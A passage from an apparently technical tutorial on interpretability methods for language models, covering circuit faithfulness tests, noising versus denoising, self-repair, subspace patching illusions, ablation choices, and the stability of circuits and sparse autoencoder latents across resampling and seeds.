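If the model has a second route that the circuit lacks, the model will still perform the task after a set of heads K is removed from both, but the circuit will not. The smaller circuit failed this test when K was a random set or a whole group of heads. The full circuit passed in both cases but is still incomplete. When Wang and colleagues searched for the worst possible K, they found gaps between the model and the circuit of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's whole logit difference.

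A third test, *minimality*, checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. For every head, the researchers found a set K of other heads such that removing the head after removing K changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value. They left the MLPs intact in all these experiments, so the tests don't measure what the MLPs contribute.

### A circuit for a difference

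If a component produces the same activation on both prompts, M_e(x′) equals M_e(x) and its score is zero, however much the model depends on it. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, exchanging activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but misses a component that recognises both as political leaders or one that makes the model answer with a country.

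The same prompt can therefore yield several circuits depending on the counterfactual, and none of them is the whole circuit for completing the sentence. Patching the Colosseum prompt with activations from a Louvre prompt finds the components that process the landmark. Using an Italian version of the prompt instead finds the components that process the language. Comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls.

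The indirect object circuit has the same limit. The three-name sentences have the same grammar as the originals, so any component that detects that a person should follow "gave a drink to" would behave the same way on both and would not appear among the 26 heads. A report of a circuit should therefore state the counterfactual along with the behaviour.

### AND and OR gates

Researchers can exchange activations in either direction. *Noising* puts counterfactual activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. *Denoising* puts clean activations into a counterfactual run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two methods can find different components.

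Suppose components A and B are both on (1) in the clean run and off (0) in the counterfactual run. A third component combines them. It could be an AND gate, which is on only if both inputs are on, an OR gate, which is on if at least one input is on, or an adder, which outputs their sum.

| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, with A from the counterfactual run | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
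| Counterfactual, with A from the clean run | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Counterfactual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising A switches the AND gate off but leaves the OR gate on, because B is still on. Denoising A switches the OR gate on but leaves the AND gate off, because B is still off. Only the adder responds to both noising and denoising. The same holds for B, so noising alone misses both inputs of an OR gate, and denoising alone misses both inputs of an AND gate.

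These four rows are the four cells of a factorial design. The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND gate, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR gate, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the adder. Noising measures the effect of A when B is present, and denoising measures it when B is absent. They agree only if there is no interaction, which is the assumption of pure insertion.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses the gates to explain how a circuit can be faithful but incomplete. To reproduce the model's behaviour, a circuit needs every input of its AND gates and adders but only one input of each OR gate. It can omit the other OR inputs without performing worse, which is how the smaller indirect object circuit did so well without the backup heads.

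*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) proposes running both procedures and classifying an edge as part of an adder if both find it. This works when components are either on or off, but real effects come in degrees, so the label can depend on the cutoff for counting an effect. For the unit in the earlier two-by-two example, noising A lowers the reading by 5 and denoising A raises it by 2. With a cutoff of 3, only noising finds A, so it looks like an input to an AND gate, but with a cutoff of 1, both procedures find A and it looks like an input to an adder.

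Noising and denoising can also give different results when components act one after another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that finds both words there raises the score of "Prize". The counterfactual prompts are random words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words matter. If the researcher denoises one component at a time, only the neuron restores "Prize", because its clean activation already contains everything the head and the two words contributed. Earlier components may therefore have done most of the computation even when denoising a single later component restores the answer.

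An unsuccessful patch doesn't mean that a component is irrelevant, either. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, says that if a denoising patch leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was elsewhere. But in the Nobel example, the head carries relevant information, and restoring it alone doesn't change the output while "Peace" is missing.

### Self-repair

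Removing all three name mover heads hardly hurt GPT-2 small's performance. Wang and colleagues then repeated the path patching on the damaged model and picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the output, the backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of them had behaved much like name movers. Two had attended to both names equally and copied both, one had mostly copied John, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the model learned to compensate because it was trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network.

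Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backups as OR gates with some loss. They cite a study by McGrath and colleagues in which later components made up for about 70% of a lost effect. If a head adds 2 to the logit difference and backups replace 1.4 of that, ablating the head lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. A second head that adds 1 and has no backup would look more important than the first.

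Path patching partly solves this problem. If the researcher replaces only what the head sends directly to the output, later heads receive their usual input and don't compensate, so she measures the full 2 that the head contributes in normal operation. Ordinary ablation gives 0.6, which is what the model would lose without the head. The difference is the amount that later heads repair.

Whether backup heads belong in the circuit depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Wang and colleagues included them. Someone who only wants to know how the intact model picks "Mary" could reasonably leave out any that contribute nothing until another head fails.

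### Waking a dormant pathway

A head or MLP usually carries more than one feature, so researchers often exchange only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If v is a vector of length one, and h_A and h_B are the activations on two prompts, patching from A into B along v gives

h = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output through a pathway that the model does not normally use. They call this an *interpretability illusion*, and two dimensions are enough to produce it. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but is *disconnected*, meaning that no later part of the model uses it. The second entry is *dormant*, meaning that it can affect the output but is 0 on every real prompt. The table shows the result of patching from A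 into B.

| What she exchanges | Activation on prompt B afterwards | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | None |
| The first entry | (1, 0) | None |
| The second entry | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both entries | (1, 0) | None |
| The part along v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changes |

In the last row, v · h_A is 1/√2 and v · h_B is −1/√2. Their difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 v = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The two prompts differ only in the entry that has no effect, but because v is diagonal, the patch also changes the entry that has an effect. The result, (0, 1), is an activation the model never produces on its own.

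Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal about where the repeated name first appeared, using *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the model's answers as intended. They applied it separately to the MLP in layer 8 and to the residual stream after that layer. The MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but had seemed unimportant to Wang and colleagues. The table gives the share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A share above 100 percent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

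| What they exchanged | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Only the trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar. In the MLP, the direction has a large effect that mostly disappears when Makelov and colleagues remove the part of the direction that cannot influence the MLP's output, and exchanging the whole activation even helps the model slightly. This MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 entries and its output has only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions cannot influence its output. The researchers tested the directions on new names and sentence templates, which makes overfitting an unlikely explanation. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights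 with random numbers, which can't have learned anything about names.

Several of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these results as facts about the geometry of representations rather than illusions, and argue that the test would also reject directions that everyone accepts. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second plus the third. The third value carries x to the output, so (0, 0, 1) is the intended direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching with this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect.

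That figure holds only if we don't rescale the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and if we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length, the patch has its full effect again. But the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the test too, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves say that the distinction is artificial there, since a rotation of the hidden layer would reverse the directions' roles. Their argument relies on the real model, where there was already evidence that the signal travels through attention heads and skips the MLP.

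Wu and colleagues also object to measuring the effect by logit difference. Patching along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2 percent of the time, which they interpret as finding no structure. They point out that lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would remove about half the logit difference without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit has several contributors, so a component is important if patching it removes half the difference, even if patching it alone never changes the answer. Wu and colleagues' own results support this. No direction in any single head of layer 8 changed the answer, but a direction in the heads' combined output did so about 48 percent of the time. Counting only changed answers can make a sum of small contributions look like an AND gate.

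The papers disagree about less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also conclude that this MLP carries hardly any information about the position of the names, so on either account a researcher would be wrong to report that the model keeps that information there. She can guard against this mistake by also exchanging the whole activation, and by being suspicious if a direction has a much larger effect than the component that contains it.

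### Deleting information and supplying false information

Suppose a component writes +1 when Mary is the right answer and −1 when John is, and each unit adds 2 to the logit difference, Mary's logit minus John's. On a prompt where Mary is right, replacing +1 with 0 lowers the logit difference by 2. Replacing it with −1, the value from a prompt where John is right, lowers it by 4. Half of that drop of 4 comes from losing the correct information and half from receiving incorrect information.

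Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call these effects *deletion* and *spoofing*. Spoofing can make the model treat one input as another. It can also give the model information that conflicts with what its other components provide, which can lead to activations unlike any in training. Wang and colleagues' experiment with reversed signals from the S-inhibition heads made the model treat one input as another. The false signal made it favor the wrong name, while deleting the signal would have left it with less information for choosing between the names.

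Spoofing is a problem when a researcher uses the size of the effect to measure how much the model depends on the component, but not when she only wants to know which component carries the difference between two prompts. Setting the activation to zero does not avoid the problem, because zero is a very unusual value for a component that normally outputs 9 or 11. The average, 10, is closer to neutral, but the component may never produce it either.

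Li and Janson solve this by replacing the component's activation with the constant that damages the model's predictions least, which they find by training. Because the constant is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the prompt the model is processing. Neither does zero, the average activation, or an activation from another randomly chosen prompt. If one of these replacements does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

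They measured this on the indirect object task. For the median attention head or MLP, replacing the output with the best constant did 11 percent as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33 percent as much as using its average, and 18 percent as much as using an activation from a random prompt. On this reasoning, most of a typical component's apparent importance under the older methods came from false information. The best constant also ranked components much as patching from the three-name sentences did, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 between zero and that patching. The two may agree because a counterfactual that shares most of its words with the original gives the model less conflicting information.

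Training the constant can also hide what a component does, because the constant can learn whatever all the prompts in the dataset have in common. If the next word is a name in every prompt and a component only signals this, the best constant will be that signal, and the component will appear to do nothing.

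## Testing whether a circuit recurs

A discovery method returns a circuit for whatever prompts a researcher gives it, so finding a circuit is no evidence that another sample of prompts would produce the same one. To check, the researcher has to repeat the whole procedure on different prompts and compare the circuits.

### Comparing two circuits

The *bootstrap* is a standard way to get different data without writing new prompts. From a dataset of 500 prompts, the researcher draws 500 at random, putting each one back before she draws the next. Some prompts appear several times in the new dataset, and about 37 percent don't appear at all. For each of perhaps 100 such datasets, she scores every edge again and selects a circuit. She needs to repeat the selection as well as the scoring because a small change in a score can move an edge across the cutoff.

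To compare two circuits, she divides the number of edges they share by the number of distinct edges in the two together. This is the *Jaccard index*:

J = |E₁ ∩ E₂| / |E₁ ∪ E₂|.

Suppose the first run returns the edges a, b, c and d, and the second returns a, b, c and e. The circuits share three of the five distinct edges, so their Jaccard index is J = 3/5 = 0.6, even though each contains three quarters of the other. If two circuits have k edges each and share s of them, J = s/(2k − s), so an index of 0.8 means they share 89 percent of their edges. Differences in size also limit the index. A circuit of 10 edges and one of 100 can't score above 0.1, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

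Two runs can return the same circuit even if it doesn't do the task, so the researcher also needs the *circuit error*, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

### Resampling the data

Méloux and colleagues ran this test with 100 bootstrap samples on three tasks: identifying the indirect object, choosing a verb that agrees in number with its subject, and giving a year later than a stated one. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points.

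They began with the scores of single edges. In GPT-2 small, where they had enough compute for exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With the basic first-order approximation, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this variation, so it does not by itself make a circuit unstable. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. Instability arises at the cutoff, where many edges have similar averages but the rule keeps some and drops others.

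The researchers then compared the selected circuits. Besides the bootstrap, they used fresh datasets from the same prompt generators.

| Task and model | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | Fresh data: overlap | Fresh data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Indirect object, Llama | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Indirect object, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
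| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Verb agreement, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on fresh datasets and 0.799 on paraphrased prompts. The last figure leaves out verb agreement, whose prompts were too simple to paraphrase. On the five combinations of task and model that all three tests cover, the averages are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, which puts the bootstrap result even further below the other two.

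Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than the particular edges. But the gap between the bootstrap and fresh-data overlaps is larger than expected. A bootstrap is meant to estimate how much results would vary between fresh datasets of the same size, so the two overlaps should be fairly close. The original datasets may have differed from the fresh ones in size or content. For the indirect object task in Llama, the error also drops from 0.66 to 0.15 on fresh data, which is hard to explain by sampling noise.

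Those errors raise the possibility that much of the instability comes from circuits that never captured the behaviour. If a circuit disagrees with the model on two thirds of the prompts, it matters little whether the next run finds the same one. The indirect object results fit this explanation, since overlap rises sharply where error falls. But in the later-year results, the bootstrap circuits agreed with the model on four prompts in five and still overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42. For verb agreement in the Llama models, the circuits overlapped by nearly 0.7 despite errors of 0.75 to 0.80. Poor circuits therefore account for only some of the instability.

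### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and varied the method across seven configurations. These differed in how they estimated an edge's score, whether they combined scores across prompts by sum or median, and what they put in place of the original activations. The researchers then compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven.

For the indirect object task in Llama Instruct, the lowest overlap was 0.071, between a circuit of nine edges and a circuit of six that shared one edge. All seven circuits for this task had between 3 and 12 edges and errors of at least 0.69, so the disagreement is between circuits that mostly fail. The result for later years is more troubling because two circuits with errors of about 0.2 also overlapped little. One had 10 edges and the other had 28, and they shared three, for an overlap of 0.086.

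An even lower overlap is less concerning because it reflects a difference in circuit size. For the indirect object task in the base Llama model, one configuration returned 448 edges, the median circuit had 7, and their Jaccard index was 0.016. This is 7/448, the highest index possible for circuits of these sizes, so the large circuit must contain every edge of the small one. A report that gives a Jaccard index should therefore also give the sizes of the circuits.

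Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a minimum mean index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples for calling a circuit stable. In the table above, only verb agreement in GPT-2 small reaches it, with a perfect score. But nearly every configuration returned a one-edge circuit for that task, so very little could vary. The exception returned 21 edges, none of which was the usual one, and its error was slightly lower. A circuit can therefore pass the proposed test even when another configuration of the method would return an entirely different circuit.

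The index also counts every edge equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a stable core may persist while less important edges vary. They found some evidence of such a core when they varied the data and the settings together for the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Of the model's 32,491 edges, only 464 appeared in any of the 330 resulting circuits, and four appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits. Two circuits of 20 edges drawn at random from the whole model would almost never share an edge, so the circuits found overlap far more than chance would predict, even where most of their edges differ.

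Researchers can look for a core of recurring edges by reporting how often each edge appears, not only the average overlap. This core may not be specific to the task, however. Seven of the ten most common edges connect one MLP to another or to the output, and MLPs may be needed for almost anything the model does.

### Instability and non-identifiability

A circuit that changes from sample to sample may become stable with more data. Suppose a rule has room for one more edge and must choose between two whose true average scores are 1.00 and 0.95. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1 across prompts and vary independently, a sample of 100 prompts puts them in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time. With 10,000 prompts, that falls to about 0.02 percent, so the researcher can reliably identify the higher-scoring edge.

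*Non-identifiability* is a different problem, in which several incompatible circuits fit equally well. As with the film and restaurant reviews, even unlimited data of the same kind would not help. Méloux and colleagues attribute this point to their own earlier work from 2025. With an OR gate, for example, a circuit can reproduce the model using only one of the gate's two input edges, and it can be either one. Removing both edges from the model could reveal the redundancy.

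The bootstrap can't detect this problem reliably. If the selection rule always breaks the tie in favour of the same edge, every sample returns the same circuit and the Jaccard index is 1. If tiny differences in the data break the tie, the index is low, but two edges of nearly equal importance and too few prompts would also make it low. In GPT-2 small, the pairwise overlaps sometimes formed separate clusters, as they would if the method were switching between a few distinct solutions. Méloux and colleagues say that a handful of borderline edges could produce the same pattern, and they don't claim to have proved non-identifiability.

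### A guarantee against changes to the data

A more ambitious approach keeps only the parts of a circuit that recur when the dataset is resampled. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) delete each example from the dataset with a fixed probability p, run a discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a component if the runs show, with 99.9 percent confidence, that its probability of inclusion is above a threshold τ. They rule it out if its probability of exclusion is above τ. If neither holds, they abstain, which also leaves the component out.

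The guarantee comes from the deletions. A changed example can affect a run only if the run happens to keep it. A run drops all of r changed examples with probability pʳ, and in that case it returns what it would have returned before the change. The share of runs that include a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. A component that starts above τ keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5, or r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p.

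With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, this allows for 50 additions, removals or replacements.

Anani and colleagues conclude that the certified circuit stays the same under any such change, but their proof shows only that each certified decision keeps its majority. Suppose every run on 100 prompts includes a certain edge, but the discovery method drops the edge whenever a run's data contain a new kind of prompt. If a researcher replaces 15 of the prompts with this kind, and a run leaves out each prompt with probability 0.99, it avoids all 15 with probability 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. The edge keeps a large majority, but 0.86 is below the required 0.9, so a rerun on the new dataset would abstain and the edge would disappear from the circuit.

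The number of edits the guarantee covers varies widely. For image models, the main results cover one edit in 50 images. For GPT-2 small, they cover between 8 and 59 edits in 100 prompts, but the larger numbers require very heavy deletion. At p = 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37 percent of runs keep none. An edge can't appear in 85 percent of the runs, the lowest threshold Anani and colleagues used, unless it also appears in many of the empty ones. The procedure must therefore treat empty datasets in some special way, which they do not describe and which could affect the guarantee. Such heavy deletion also favours edges that score highly on almost every prompt, which may not be the edges with the highest average scores.

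On three tasks in GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the full accuracy of ordinary ones on held-out prompts with 38 to 75 percent fewer edges. They were still large compared with the circuits in the earlier experiments. The certified circuit for the indirect object task kept about 4,200 edges, or 12.9 percent of the model's total, whereas Méloux and colleagues' usual circuit for that task in the same model had 20 edges. On a harder version of the task with distracting clauses, certification raised accuracy from 85 to 91 percent.

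The results for images look more impressive, but the test for each class used only images of that class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100 percent. In ResNet-101, an image classifier, certified circuits recognised 95 percent of images of their own class, compared with 83 percent for ordinary circuits and 78 percent for the whole network. On photographs chosen to fool such classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94 percent and the whole network 7 percent. Since the certified circuits succeeded where the network nearly always failed, they weren't reproducing what the network does.

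Anani and colleagues also repeated the certification 40 times with new random deletions, and the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough to give a repeatable vote on the same images. Neither this result nor the guarantee covers changes in the discovery method, so two methods could each return a certified circuit for the same behaviour and the circuits could share no edges.

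### What recurs when the edges do not

Requiring two circuits to share edges is a demanding standard, because circuits with different edges may still use the same heads, or different heads that play the same roles. Tigges and colleagues (2024) compared circuits in this looser sense in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, following models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. Different attention heads could take over a role during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar algorithms appeared in models of different sizes. A researcher who compared only lists of heads would have concluded that the circuit did not recur.

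A mechanism may serve more than one behaviour, so researchers can also test whether a circuit recurs across tasks. In *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) borrowed a distinction from research on the brain. *Formal* tasks involve getting the form of language right, such as making a verb agree with its subject. *Functional* tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which object is in which box. If a model had a single language network like the one some neuroscientists describe, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with one another and hardly at all with circuits for functional tasks.

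One study tested five formal and five functional tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. For each task, it used the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance. These circuits contained between 0.4 and 4.75 percent of the model's edges on average. The median overlap between circuits for different tasks was 0.11. It was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal task and a functional one, so the overlaps gave little sign of a separate language network.

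Part of the reason is that the index is always low when two circuits differ greatly in size. The smallest circuit, for matching pronouns to gendered nouns, averaged 0.4 percent of the edges, and the largest, for naming the category a thing belongs to, averaged 4.75 percent. Two circuits of those sizes could not overlap by more than 0.084, even if the larger contained the smaller. Hanna and colleagues also built random circuits for comparison, and these mostly overlapped with the real ones by less than 0.02, so 0.11 is well above chance.

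It is also hard to say what counts as a high overlap without knowing how much the circuits found for a single task overlap when the prompts are resampled. Hanna and colleagues did not resample their data, but they compared three versions of the later-year task in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, using dates, prices, and a list of increasing numbers. The circuits overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.31. Méloux and colleagues got 0.33 to 0.42 for bootstrap samples of a single version in the smaller Llama models. The comparison is loose because the models and circuit sizes differ, but changing the subject matter may lower the overlap only a little more than redrawing the prompts does.

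Some parts did recur in every task's circuit, including all the MLPs. Of the edges common to all the circuits, 69 percent ran from one MLP to another, at every depth of the model. Removing the common edges cut the circuits to half their size or less but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. The stable core in GPT-2 small also consisted largely of connections between MLPs. An edge that recurs in every sample may therefore be one the model needs for any task, so a researcher explaining a particular behaviour should check whether its most stable edges also appear in circuits for unrelated behaviours.

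Hanna and colleagues then measured whether one task's circuit could perform another task, on a scale where 0 is the model's performance on corrupted prompts and 1 is its normal performance. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. For mixed pairs, it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which type of task supplied the circuit. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed a group separate from the functional ones. The grouping was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons instead of edges. Even the scores within each type are low, and a typical circuit for one formal task recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

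The two measures can disagree about the same pair. Hanna and colleagues rewrote the later-year task without words, asking the model to continue "1842 < 18". The new circuit shared very few edges with the one for the original sentence, yet performance across the two versions was close to that of the full model. They suggest that models may have several sets of components that can each do the same job, much as different neural circuits in the brain can produce the same behaviour. If so, researchers can claim that the components they found are enough for the task, but not that they are the only circuit for it. An explanation of those components may then describe only one of the ways the model does the task.

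## Testing whether a sparse autoencoder's latents recur

Researchers find both directions and circuits using a contrast, so they can only find properties they thought to vary. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns from activations on ordinary text and produces thousands of candidate features at once. As with circuits, researchers have to repeat the procedure to find out whether it produces the same candidates.

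### How an SAE proposes candidates

SAE's *encoder* turns an activation h into a list of latent values z, and its *decoder* turns that list back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training sets the numbers in each W and b. The function σ makes most entries of z zero and the rest positive. Each latent has a row in W_enc, which determines when it is active, and a column in W_dec, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. In a typical SAE for GPT-2 small, h has 768 numbers and z has 16,384, of which 64 might be positive for any one token.

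Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α S(z),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and S(z) penalises the SAE for using many latents. In the standard design, called a ReLU SAE, σ replaces negative values with zero and S is the sum of the entries of z. A *TopK* SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps the k largest entries.

A sparse autoencoder's training loss has no term for truth, refusal or any other concept, so researchers name a latent after training by reading passages in which it is active. Training also starts from random numbers, and different seeds can produce different dictionaries of latents, so a given latent may appear only because of the seed used.

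### Matching two dictionaries

To test for recurrence, the researcher trains a second SAE on the same activations with a different random seed and looks for matching latents. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so she compares their directions rather than their indices. She usually counts two latents as a match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which is far higher than unrelated directions in 768 dimensions would normally reach but still allows an angle of about 45 degrees.

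The researcher also has to decide whether two latents may share a counterpart. Suppose latents A1 and A2 in one SAE have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with latent B1 in the other, and 0.1 and 0.2 with B2. Under *nearest-neighbour matching*, A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, and both count as recurring. *One-to-one matching* uses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which matches A1 to B1 and A2 to B2, so only A1 counts as recurring. One-to-one matching is better for testing whether the two dictionaries are the same, but nearest-neighbour matching is enough to test whether a single candidate has a counterpart.

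Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched latents one-to-one between SAEs. They counted a pair as shared only if the encoder and decoder weights gave the same match, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two TopK SAEs trained on an MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 latents, despite seeing the same data in the same order. In Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent.

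Training more SAEs didn't produce a complete list. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 percent of a typical SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Many of the latents without counterparts were easy to describe. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict quite accurately where the latent would be active. A clear description is therefore no evidence that a latent will recur.

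### How often each latent returns

Comparing two runs can't distinguish a latent that recurs half the time from one that nearly always does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at layer 7, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They matched each latent to its nearest neighbour, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same pairs.

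The average latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the other runs. About 52 percent of latents were *stable*, reappearing at least 95 percent of the time, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, reappearing at most 5 percent of the time. The remaining 38 percent fell in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group mattered by removing latents from the reconstruction. Stable latents are active about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-word predictions when the researchers put the damaged reconstruction back into the model.

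Stable and unstable latents also respond to different kinds of text. A language model wrote a description of each latent. Among the descriptions that predicted activity well, 38.9 percent of those for unstable latents contained the word "substring", compared with 11.3 percent of those for stable latents. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1 percent of the descriptions for unstable latents and 32.0 percent of those for stable ones. A typical unstable latent was active on words beginning with "Tor", while a typical stable latent was active on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

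It would be easy to dismiss the unstable latents as noise, but as a group they occupy much the same part of activation space in every run. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has them along

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The two sets are different *bases*, or choices of axes, for the whole space. No latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so none recurs at a threshold of 0.7.

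In GPT-2, the unstable latents effectively occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, while equally large groups of stable latents occupied about 620. The main dimensions of one run's unstable group captured another run's unstable group nearly as well as that second group's own main dimensions did. This comparison matters because even a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture about 65 percent of a typical vector's squared length.

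Gerasimov and colleagues also built artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from every seed recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A shared subspace can therefore cause instability, though the researchers say this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

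Longer training only partly reduces the share of unstable latents. As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, that share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8 percent.

### Predicting recurrence from one run

Few researchers can train 96 SAEs, or even a second large one. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds at each of three sparsity levels, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs.

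| Active latents per token (k) | Stable latents | Latents active often enough to study |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 97.3% |
| 128 | 55.7% | 89.4% |
| 256 | 3.4% | 21.4% |

Dead latents don't explain the collapse at k = 256. Although 69 percent of the latents were never active, only about 16 percent of the active ones were stable. An activation in this model has only 512 numbers, so describing it with 256 latents is hardly sparse, and there is little to favour one dictionary over another.

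Lim and colleagues then trained a classifier on six statistics from a single SAE, such as how often a latent is active and how much the reconstruction worsens without it. At k = 64, the classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for activation frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 82 percent, was *neighbour crowding*, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

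Crowded latents recurred more often than less crowded ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a crowded region seems to offer more ways to place latents. Matched latents tended to be active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the next-best candidates had correlations near zero. This is evidence against the possibility that a latent in a crowded region might match a neighbour of its true counterpart instead.

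A classifier trained on Pythia 70M worked almost as well on two larger Pythia models. On GPT-2 small, it did worse than chance at first but reached 77 percent after the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model. They had left out latents that matched in only one of the two other runs, and those latents are probably the hardest to classify. The statistics could help researchers choose which latents to examine first, but they should still train another SAE to check whether an important latent recurs.

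### Why the percentages are not comparable

The figures in these studies range from under 2 percent to 64 percent, even though the studies appear to measure the same thing. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) report the lowest figure in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, where they trained ordinary TopK SAEs as a baseline for a new method.

| Study | Model | Latents | What counts as recurring | Share |
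|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | Encoder and decoder match in one other run | 30% |
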